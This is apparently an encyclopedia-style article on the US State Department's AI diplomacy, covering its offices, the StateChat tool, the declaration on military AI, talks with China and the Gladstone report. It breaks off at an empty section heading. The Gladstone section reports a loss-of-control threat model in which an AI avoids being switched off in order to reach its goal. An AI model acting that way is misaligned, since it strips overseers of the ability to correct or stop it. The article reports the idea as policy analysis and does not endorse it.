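# The U.S. State Department and international AI diplomacy

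## The offices built for AI diplomacy, and the department's own use of AI

The State Department is the foreign ministry of the United States. It handles artificial intelligence (AI) as it handles trade or arms control. Its diplomats negotiate texts with other governments, vote at the United Nations, pay for programmes abroad and use cables, the official messages between Washington and its posts, to tell embassies what position to take. AI became a regular part of this work only in the early 2020s. Since then the department has launched a declaration on military AI, led the drafting of a UN General Assembly resolution on civilian AI and, from December 2025, assembled a coalition on the supply chains behind AI chips.

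Other agencies control much of what foreign governments want from Washington on AI. Export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go to which foreign buyers, are the clearest case. In an account of its national security work, the Department of Commerce (2024) counts an "expanded export control regime" among the powers that Congress and the Biden administration gave it. The State Department helps to review licence applications and licenses arms exports itself, but its diplomats cannot promise a foreign minister a shipment of advanced chips. The Pentagon writes the rules for American weapons. The White House often leads on AI policy as a whole, and the president can overrule any of these agencies.

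The department's remaining task is to speak for the other federal agencies abroad. *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025), testimony to Congress by a director at its audit arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described State as the leader of American international efforts on cyberspace. In that role, State has to coordinate with the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury.

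### Why the department wanted new offices

Until January 2021, no single office or bureau at State was in charge of emerging technology, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, emphasized this gap the most. *A Favorable International Technology Order*, a chapter of NSCAI's March 2021 final report, said that the department had "no clear lead" for technology policy or diplomacy and that allies regularly did not know which senior official to approach about AI, 5G networks or quantum computing.

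The Commission's underlying argument was about China. NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020), an earlier memo, noted that China had overtaken the United States in diplomatic missions, 276 to 273, and was working to shape technical standards abroad while the United States had no comparable effort. The memo also proposed working with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips, from reaching China. The proposal is a good example of what diplomacy could add to export controls, because a U.S. agency can restrict American exporters, but Dutch and Japanese restrictions depend on persuading those governments.

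The 2020 memo asked the department to change itself in four ways:

- set up a council of senior leaders on innovation and technology;
- open a bureau for cyberspace security and emerging technology, which the department had already proposed;
- place dedicated technology officers in embassies and consulates, and expand its presence in technology hubs;
- put AI into the courses of the Foreign Service Institute, where diplomats train.

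In its final report, the Commission wanted State to lead an international science and technology strategy centred on an "Emerging Technology Coalition" of democracies. Members would align their policies on standards, joint research, data sharing, export controls and investment screening, and would jointly finance alternatives to Chinese digital infrastructure. But the Commission did not expect State to run all technology policy. A draft order in NSCAI (2021) would have created a Technology Competitiveness Council chaired by the vice president, with the secretary of state as one of many members.

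The bureau came first, and its original design failed. In June 2019 the department told Congress that it planned an office limited to security. Members of Congress had meanwhile introduced a bill for a broader office that would also cover the digital economy and internet freedom. GAO's January 2021 review, *Cyber Diplomacy*, recorded that two advisory bodies also disagreed about the bureau's rank. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission wanted it to report to the under secretary for political affairs or someone higher, while NSCAI wanted it under the official responsible for arms control. GAO also found that State had not consulted the other agencies involved or shown that its plan was based on data or evidence.

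Secretary Mike Pompeo approved the security bureau anyway in his last weeks in office, but his successor, Antony Blinken, put it under review. In May and June 2021, State held the consultations with other agencies that GAO had asked for. In July, Blinken told a conference convened by the Commission about his plans for "cyber and tech diplomacy" and for technology partnerships with other democracies (Peterson, 2021). Later that summer, a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the main objection to Pompeo's design, that it focused too narrowly on security (CNAS, 2021). That autumn, Blinken announced a broader bureau and a separate technology envoy, which he said would bring "greater leadership and accountability" (PubKGroup, *State Dept. to Create Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy*).

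### The cyber bureau, the envoy and the chip fund

The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy opened in April 2022. It has three policy units. International Cyberspace Security handles talks on how states behave in cyberspace. International Information and Communications Policy deals with telecommunications networks, including 5G, and the security of their supply chains. The Coordinator for Digital Freedom covers privacy, human rights and access to the internet. No unit has AI in its name, and the bureau has handled AI mostly as part of digital policy.

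Congress wrote the bureau into law in December 2022 through the annual defence authorization act. The U.S. Code chapter *Information Security and Cyber Diplomacy* sets out the policy the bureau serves, which commits the United States to an "open, interoperable, reliable, and secure internet" under a governance model that includes companies and civil society as well as governments. An ambassador-at-large, whom the Senate must confirm, heads the bureau. The first was Nathaniel Fick, a former Marine officer who had run the cybersecurity company Endgame and who served from September 2022 to January 2025.

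The bureau originally reported to the deputy secretary of state, a higher reporting line than NSCAI had proposed. The Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which began work in January 2023, reported directly to the secretary. Seth Center, the deputy envoy, built up the office. The State Department's founding announcement, *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023), lists AI alongside biotechnology, advanced computing and quantum technology. The office's mission statement made it the "focal point for strategic competition" in these fields and for cooperation on them with allies.

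So two offices were responsible for AI. Officials in the cyber bureau acknowledged to GAO that their work overlapped with the envoy's, for instance where AI policy meets internet governance. They said the bureau handled broad digital questions and partnerships, while the envoy's office worked with partners on particular technologies. An ally with a question about AI may not have found this much clearer than the confusion of 2021. The 2025 reorganization changed the division of responsibilities again, and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats now handles hostile uses of AI, according to Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026).

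Money for programmes came separately, from the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which gave State $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year from fiscal year 2023. The department put it into the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, which pays for work abroad on secure telecommunications and semiconductor supply chains. Some of the money went to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, to study whether countries such as Costa Rica, Vietnam and the Philippines could assemble, test and package more chips. The fund is small compared with the $39 billion in domestic manufacturing subsidies that the Commerce Department hands out under the same act, but its $100 million a year is about four times what the cyber bureau had in each of the fiscal years 2023 and 2024 (about $24 million, with 108 positions).

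The department took most of the Commission's advice on organization. The bureau exists and has a wider remit than the one proposed in the 2020 memo. The Foreign Service Institute has a course for cyber and digital policy officers, and a bureau official told GAO that more than 250 people had trained since 2023. GAO's account of the new structure does not include the council of senior leaders. The department carried out less of the larger international plan. No single Emerging Technology Coalition formed in the Biden years, and diplomats worked through separate forums such as the Trade and Technology Council with the European Union. The department did write a strategy, the *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024), but it covered digital policy rather than science and technology as a whole.

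State carried out both recommendations GAO made while the bureau was being planned. State officials told GAO that the bureau's rank had helped it get past bureaucratic obstacles and brought senior attention to cyber policy. GAO based its January 2024 study of the bureau on program documents and interviews with State officials, so this evidence comes from the people whose work was under review. In April 2025, Love-Grayer told Congress that GAO had not assessed progress towards the goals of the 2024 strategy and that it was too early to tell whether the bureau's efforts were producing measurable results.

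Love-Grayer was more definite about staffing. The bureau was running by 2023 but still had to train its staff and hire more. It aimed to have a trained officer at every embassy by the end of 2024, and the department made fluency in cyber topics a criterion in choosing ambassadors. Fick told the auditors that he expected trouble competing with private employers for skilled people. Dividing roles was also difficult because the department deliberately shares responsibility for cyber issues among several bureaus, including the bureau for democracy and human rights, which works on internet freedom. In her testimony for a House Subcommittee on Europe hearing on the department's reauthorization, Love-Grayer warned that plans to consolidate State's functions could make it harder for the bureau to keep enough expertise.

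### The department as a user of AI

While these offices were taking shape, other parts of the department were bringing AI into its own paperwork. The Center for Analytics leads that effort. The State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) dates this data office to 2019. In November 2023 the department published its first Enterprise AI Strategy, for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Its four goals were secure infrastructure for AI, a workforce at ease with the technology, responsible use, and innovation. According to MeriTalk, the successor, released at the end of September 2025, merges data and AI into one plan with two goals, "cutting-edge statecraft" and the adoption of technology.

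Federal agencies also publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI, which Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* draws on. State's early entries included forecasts of conflict and the machine review of old cables for declassification. The department also piloted AI for public-records requests. It reported more than 20,000 pending cases and more than 15,000 new ones a year (State Department, 2024). Processing them took 267 full-time staff and $65 million annually, and the average request took 190 days.

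The department's most visible AI product is StateChat, an internal chatbot for material that is sensitive but not classified. Diplomats use it to draft, summarize and research in a department whose staff wrote an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF). TMF, which finances computing projects across the federal government, put $18.2 million into the department's generative AI. StateChat grew from 150 users in the first tests to 8,000 in a five-month trial and 23,000 by the end of its first quarter of live operation, according to ExecutiveGov. By June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users and had been adopted at 98% of diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*. That is about three quarters of the department's workforce, which TMF puts at 80,000.

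The department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, which adds that people familiar with the tool are not always confident using it. If this count is comparable to the count of users, several thousand users have had no training.

The claims about time saved come largely from a survey in August and September 2025, in which 2,706 employees gave usable answers. Ninety percent of regular users reported saving time, on average 1.6 hours a week per task. TMF gives an average of two hours a week and projects nearly two million hours saved in 2026, worth $94 million. Spread across all 62,000 users, that projection is under 40 minutes each per week, so the two-hour average probably describes the keener users. All these figures rest on employees' own estimates, and they do not measure whether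 the cables got better or whether anyone had to correct them afterwards.

Some uses go beyond drafting. In June 2025 a cable announced that StateChat would help choose the foreign service officers who sit on selection boards, the annual panels that decide on promotions, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job* (2025). Board members would still make the promotion decisions themselves.

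A dispute that did not involve the department later showed how much StateChat depends on its suppliers. On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department moved StateChat from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to an internal document reported in Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The old model's training data ran to June 2025, but the new one's ended in May 2024. Unless users supplied newer material, diplomats in March 2026 were consulting a system with no information about the previous 22 months, including the change of administration. On 26 March a federal court in California paused the directive, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, restored Anthropic's products to its own listings (GSA, 2026).

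In a July 2026 playbook based on its own experience, the department advises other agencies to settle rules for data and AI first, then run small pilots and expand the ones that prove useful, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). It also recommends a shared platform for many tools rather than a single chatbot. State's own planned next step is a set of AI agents that work together on longer tasks.

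### AI in the review of student visas

In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the department was starting "Catch and Revoke", an effort that would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The aim was to find foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other groups that the United States lists as terrorist organizations, and to cancel their visas. Officials would also check news reports of campus protests and lawsuits by Jewish students.

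A senior official told Axios that a department that takes national security seriously would be negligent to ignore publicly available information. Secretary Marco Rubio defended the revocations, arguing that a visa is a privilege the government may withdraw. In late March he said there might be more than 300 revocations, but he did not say how many began with a software match.

Civil-liberties groups raised two objections. The first was about accuracy. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organization, argued that AI tools cannot be trusted with the nuances of speech about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A classifier may confuse a post that quotes a slogan to condemn it with one that endorses it. The second objection, which would apply even if the classifier were perfect, was that the government should not search for lawful opinions in order to punish them.

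The courts have dealt mainly with the second. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled, in a Massachusetts case brought by the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association, that the administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech. The evidence at trial pointed to rather ordinary methods. A Homeland Security official testified that analysts had reviewed some 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that lists critics of Israel, and had sent reports on some of these people to the State Department. In October three labour unions sued over the social media monitoring itself, including the automated monitoring.

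In January 2026, Young ordered a remedy that was narrower than his finding. It protects noncitizen members of the two associations. If the government worsens their immigration status, the court will presume retaliation unless officials can show a legitimate reason. The order does not bar the department from using AI to review visa holders.

In June 2025 an unknown person used AI against the department, imitating Rubio's voice and writing style to contact three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal. The Washington Post revealed the impersonation in July, citing a cable that warned diplomats about it. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had been unsuccessful and not very sophisticated.

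## Military AI and the talks with China, 2023 to 2026

The department's main initiative on military AI began on 16 February 2023, when it published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. The declaration lists good practices for armed forces, and the department invited other governments to endorse it. Governments that do so make a commitment that is not binding under international law. The content came largely from the Pentagon. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a law journal article, traces the approach to the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy and the five ethical principles that followed in 2020.

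The declaration applies to much more than weapons. The line-by-line commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) lists, among the systems covered, software that supports commanders' decisions, intelligence analysis, payroll and even promotions. Steene is a Pentagon adviser who helped to develop the declaration.

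### From twelve practices to ten measures

The February version had twelve practices, listed in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. By late October, no government had publicly endorsed them. The department revised the text to gain broader support for it, and the version released in November had ten measures.

The November text dropped the practice on nuclear weapons, which would have committed states to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that some governments thought such a rule legitimized nuclear weapons. The deletion removed the declaration's most concrete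 promise, but it probably helped win endorsements, since Austria, Ireland and Malta, which have all joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, endorsed the November text.

The other missing practice, on continued discussions among endorsers, moved to a list of commitments at the end and lost a sentence about exports of military AI. Several smaller edits gave militaries more room. The November text still required personnel to exercise appropriate care, but dropped the phrase "including appropriate levels of human judgment". The ability to switch off a system that misbehaved, which the February text had required, became one example of a suitable safeguard. The revision also added, among other things, a warning about automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking about it.

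A military that took the ten measures seriously would still have a lot to do. Senior officials would have to oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". With some exceptions, the Pentagon has senior officials review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Anyone who uses a system, or approves its use, would need enough training to judge when to rely on it. An officer given a list of suggested targets, for instance, would have to know when the software tends to make mistakes.

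Testing would have to cover each of a system's defined uses and continue for as long as the military keeps the system. If the system keeps learning after delivery, someone has to check that this has not weakened its safety features. The military would also need safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. Steene and Jenks say the strictness of tests and safeguards should depend on how much harm a failure could do, so those for a payroll program could be less strict than those for a missile.

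### Endorsers and working groups

Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsers of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) on 1 November 2023. By the middle of the month there were 46, including the United States, and the Pentagon reporter Vergun (2023) soon gave the figure as 47 in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. The count reached 54 by March 2024 and 58 at the end of that year. The declaration's official list of 46 is mostly European, with four African governments and none from Latin America. China is not on the list, although some secondary accounts wrongly name it as an endorser.

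The endorsers first met on 19 and 20 March 2024, behind closed doors at the University of Maryland. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) counts 161 participants from 60 countries. Fourteen of those countries were observers that had not endorsed the text, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The meeting set up three working groups:

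- assurance, led by the United States and Bahrain, on defined uses, testing and safeguards;
- accountability, led by Canada and Portugal, on training, documentation and appropriate care;
- oversight, led by Austria, on legal reviews, senior officials and unintended bias.

Together the groups covered every measure except the general one, that militaries should adopt the principles.

The department wanted endorsers to take turns hosting a yearly meeting, and it planned the second for 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), SIPRI's review of 2025, records no such meeting and mentions the declaration only as one of the initiatives listed in a UN report. The declaration has no inspectors or deadlines, so most of its effect depends on regular meetings.

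### Whether a non-binding text was worth having

State officials defended the declaration for its speed and reach. It gained 58 endorsers in under two years, whereas diplomats had discussed autonomous weapons for a decade without agreeing on a definition. A senior official told Breaking Defense that disagreements in the treaty talks should not stop governments from making progress elsewhere. The official also said the preparations were useful because each government had to work out which of its agencies dealt with military AI. Assistant Secretary Mallory Stewart argued that governments could discuss their difficulties more usefully in private. The Pentagon presented an online toolkit for developing AI responsibly, which less experienced militaries could borrow from.

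An official of Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of groups that campaign for a treaty, called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The alliance wants a ban, but the declaration does not prohibit any weapons. It also has no verification system. Endorsers promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and they decide what is appropriate. Steene and Jenks confirm that the auditing measure gives access only to a state's own defence personnel. As of March 2024, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India had not endorsed the declaration.

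The most serious of these problems seems to be that China and Russia, the main rivals, have not joined the declaration, so it cannot reassure anyone that they are showing restraint. A treaty would not easily solve this, since Russia opposes one. If the aim was to help friendly militaries avoid accidents, voluntary standards and private meetings could do some good without inspectors, though it is hard to judge from outside whether they did.

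### Existing law or a new treaty

The United States has also preferred voluntary standards for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus. American delegates argue that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers these weapons, and that governments should clarify how it applies instead of negotiating new rules.

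In 2021 the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct. In 2023 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing "draft articles" on autonomous weapons. Despite their treaty-like name, the articles mostly collected points that the Geneva group had already accepted and explained how to meet existing obligations. The group did not adopt them.

Much of the legal dispute is over whether human control is itself a duty or only a way of fulfilling other duties. In 2025 most states in the CCW group supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that humanitarian law implicitly requires such control. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States replied that control and judgment are useful guidance for complying with the law but not legal requirements.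 If Austria is right, a weapon that operates without such control is already illegal, whereas on the American view it may be lawful if its users can still meet established rules such as the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians.

The same disagreement had come up in 2024, when several states wanted to treat weapons as prohibited if nobody could explain their behaviour or trace it to a responsible person. The United States objected that this confused legal compliance with the behaviour needed to achieve it. Pakistan answered that the requirements for explainability and traceability do have a basis in humanitarian law, but that states had never had to think about them before.

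The advantage of the American position is that general rules still apply as the technology changes. Its weakness is that each military interprets the rules for its own weapons, and the states with the most advanced systems have the most to gain from a loose interpretation.

### Votes at the United Nations and the REAIM summits

Under President Biden, the United States opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons but supported UN resolutions that express concern about them and encourage talks without banning anything. In 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The United States neither voted against it nor abstained. In December 2024 it voted for the second resolution, which passed with 166 votes in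 favour, according to the United Nations.

In December 2025 the United States voted against that year's General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it, and China abstained. The United States also opposed a separate resolution on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, which passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Only Russia and North Korea had opposed the previous version of that second resolution, which the Assembly approved a year earlier by 159 to 2.

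Bruun and colleagues attribute the change on autonomous weapons partly to the new administration, and also mention geopolitical tensions and objections to the wording. The wording may well have mattered, because the 2025 resolution asked CCW members to finish their draft text "with a view to future negotiations". It explains the vote on military AI less convincingly, since that resolution's main decision was to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. Support among other states held up, and in October 2026 Stop Killer Robots reported another large majority in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

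The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, where the State Department presented its declaration. Each REAIM summit produced its own non-binding text.

| Summit | Text | Governments that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 63 | Yes | No |
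| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 | No | No |

Of the 85 countries at A Coruña, 35 accepted the twenty principles. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes attendees who blamed tensions between the United States and its European allies for some governments' reluctance to sign. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, rigorous testing, and training for operators. The department had asked other governments to accept most of these in 2023. The accountability section of REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) places legal responsibility on states and individuals rather than machines, and CCW members had agreed to much the same in 2019.

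### The CCW review conference of November 2026

The three-year mandate of the CCW's expert group ended in 2026, so its members had to decide what to do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of that year. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

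The group agreed on a text in early September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, describes it as a definition that all 128 parties accepted and a first step towards treaty talks. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on the issue, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations.

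Before the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for these weapons. After a week of talks that ended on 21 November, the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively.

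It is difficult to say how much of this was Washington's doing. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents but attributes the weakening of the outcome to Russia. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), advocacy groups also mostly blamed Russia for obstruction, although activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Because the consensus rule lets a single country block a decision, Russian resistance might have prevented a negotiating mandate even if the United States had supported one. American opposition did, however, mean that Russia was not the only major military power resisting.

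### The talks with China

The United States has discussed military AI with China mostly outside these forums. In November 2023, after meeting President Biden in California, President Xi Jinping agreed to talks on the risks and safety of AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, from the State Department's technology envoy's office, led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The meeting produced no joint statement.

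The United States and China were able to agree on a narrower subject, nuclear weapons. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean, a senior arms control official at State, said that the United States, Britain and France had committed to human control of decisions on nuclear use, and he invited China and Russia to do the same. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China thereby agreed to part of what the department had removed from the Political Declaration a year earlier.

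The Lima sentence is narrower than the February 2023 practice, which also covered actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision. Those could include using software to analyse warnings of an attack. A president who makes the final decision himself may still depend on software to understand what is happening. In 2025 Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. According to the United Nations, the First Committee also considered a resolution that autumn on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control.

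The Treasury became the public lead on AI talks with China in 2026. In September the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for dealing with incidents. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an understanding, reached in Shenzhen, on human involvement in military action. Bessent had also led the trade negotiations with Beijing since 2025. Combining the two roles gives the American side more to bargain with than the arms control diplomats had, but it exposes the AI talks to any dispute over tariffs or chips.

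The Shenzhen understanding extends the idea of human involvement from nuclear decisions to military action in general, where it is much harder to define. A soldier who approves each strike is involved, but so is a commander who launches a swarm of drones that find their own targets. CCW members, including the United States and China, have argued for years over how much human control the law requires in such cases.

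## The Gladstone report and the civilian agreements, 2022 to January 2025

While some State Department officials were preparing the declaration on military AI, others were considering whether to add AI to the dangers they monitored, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In October 2022 the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids for a report to inform that decision, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI, won the $250,000 contract that November.

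Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the company with former Pentagon official Mark Beall, had been giving such briefings since 2021. Officials often agreed the risks were serious but said another team was responsible for them. The nonproliferation bureau issued its tender after hearing from Jeremie Harris and Beall, so Gladstone had helped create the demand for the study it was then hired to do.

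### Evidence and the two dangers

Gladstone delivered its action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), on 26 February 2024 and published it two weeks later. The plan drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, AI laboratories, cloud companies and safety organizations. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that the team had also sought out sceptics and asked government weapons experts to look for faults in its recommendations.

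The Gladstone report concentrates on two dangers. The first is weaponization, in which someone uses AI to carry out a crippling cyberattack or design a biological weapon, for example. The second is loss of control, in which a system becomes too capable for people to contain. It argues that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal afterwards. Competition makes both dangers worse, because a laboratory that slows down to work on safety may lose the market to one that does not.

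Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) argued in *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, a companion volume for the department, that the leading laboratories could not stop a foreign government from stealing their models, and that a thief could adapt a stolen model for use as a weapon for a few hundred dollars. Jeremie Harris later told The Washington Times (2024) about researchers who took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work.

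### Five lines of effort

The action plan has five parts, which the authors call lines of effort:

- **Interim safeguards.** For the first one to three years, the executive branch would run an observatory to follow advanced AI, impose temporary rules on developers, create a task force to oversee them and control the supply of chips and other inputs.
- **Preparedness.** Agencies would train officials, agree on the warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans.
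- **Research.** The government would fund technical safety work, including research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. It would also develop safety standards.
- **Domestic law.** Congress would create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to license the development and deployment of advanced models. It would also define civil and criminal liability and emergency powers.
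- **International law.** The United States would seek a treaty, an International AI Agency to verify compliance, and joint controls with its allies on the AI supply chain.

The State Department would carry out much of the last part. Embassies would raise the issue of catastrophic risk with heads of state, and the American ambassador to the United Nations would start work on an intergovernmental commission.

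The proposed licensing system depends on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Developers would need permission to train models above one threshold, and training above a higher one would be illegal. The Gladstone report also recommends that the government consider banning the release of powerful models' weights, the numbers learned in training, which anyone could use to run or modify the models. Violators might go to prison. To enforce the limits, export licences could require chips to have built-in technology that reveals whether they are part of a large training run.

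The Gladstone report illustrates how a regulator might set the thresholds using "breakout" time, the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. Its example aims for a breakout time of 18 months to match OpenAI's GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions. In the resulting tiers, oversight would begin at 10²³ operations and become stricter at 10²⁴, and models above 10²⁵ would be too risky to develop for now (Mowshowitz, *On the Gladstone Report*, 2024).

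Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip at the time, would reach the last figure, 10²⁵ operations, in about 23 days. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps half that in practice, so ten thousand would do about 5 × 10¹⁸. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the example limit, although TIME described the suggested cap as just above GPT-4's level.

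The example was much stricter than existing rules. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Crossing these thresholds brings duties such as reporting or risk assessment, not a ban. By April 2025 about 30 public models had passed 10²⁵ operations, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), so a cap fixed at that level would have outlawed a large part of the industry's output within about a year. Replying to Mowshowitz, Gladstone said all its numbers were illustrations and that regulators would have to update them.

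### How people received it, and what the government did

Readers who already worried about catastrophic risk mostly liked the plan. An early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Safety Action Plan*, called it detailed and concrete, though its author had read the summary and only skimmed the rest. Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, agreed with the account of the danger and the idea of tiers, but would not have banned any training below 10²⁷ operations. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), the data scientist David Bader saw "a lot of hype" alongside real threats.

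The evidence was weaker than the number of interviews suggests. Gladstone asked some laboratory experts to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. In *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, CNN's Egan reported that the authors acknowledged these estimates were informal and probably biased. Mowshowitz complained that a few alarming quotations from 200 conversations reveal little about what the other interviewees thought. He wanted to know, for instance, what share of them considered their laboratory unprepared.

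Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs. He also asked whether a ban on open models would just move their developers to Europe. Edouard Harris responded to the general complaint about openness by saying that a model that seems safe today may be adapted for harm later, and its release cannot be undone. The plan is less convincing on how to include China. Its supply-chain controls would keep advanced technology among American allies, and Mowshowitz could not find an explanation of why Beijing would sign a treaty on those terms.

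The department distanced itself from the report, whose first page carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the department or the government. An official repeated this to CNN. The department did not answer TIME's question about whether the bureau had added AI to the risks it monitors. Congress has not created the licensing agency or the cap that the report proposed. Some later policies, such as the Commerce Department's January 2025 framework for restricting exports of advanced models, resembled parts of the plan, but there is no public evidence that they came from it.

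NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, took a different position on open models. *Policy Approaches*, part of its 2024 report, warned that the risks would persist if other countries did not also restrict model weights. The agency recommended that the government build up its own research and expertise instead of restricting open weights immediately. The idea of emergency powers returned in 2026, when a bipartisan bill raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' announcement *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

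### Digital solidarity

American diplomats were meanwhile pursuing much milder agreements. The department explained its reasoning in its international cyberspace and digital policy strategy of May 2024, which is based on "digital solidarity". Under this approach, countries that respect rights in their use of technology work towards shared goals, help one another build skills and infrastructure, and support each other after incidents such as cyberattacks.

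The strategy contrasts digital solidarity with protectionist forms of digital sovereignty, in which a country aims to control its own data, digital rules and technology. A government worried about foreign surveillance might require hospitals to keep their records on domestic servers run by domestic companies. Under digital solidarity, it would accept a foreign supplier that met agreed standards of security and privacy. This can be cheaper and safer for a small country that could not build a good cloud service itself. It also suits the United States, whose companies sell most of the world's cloud computing and many of its leading AI models.

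On AI, the strategy favoured voluntary codes, shared technical standards and help for developing countries over a single international regulator. Diplomats could pursue these aims without new legislation, which made them easier for the Biden administration to promise and for its successor to drop.

### The General Assembly resolution

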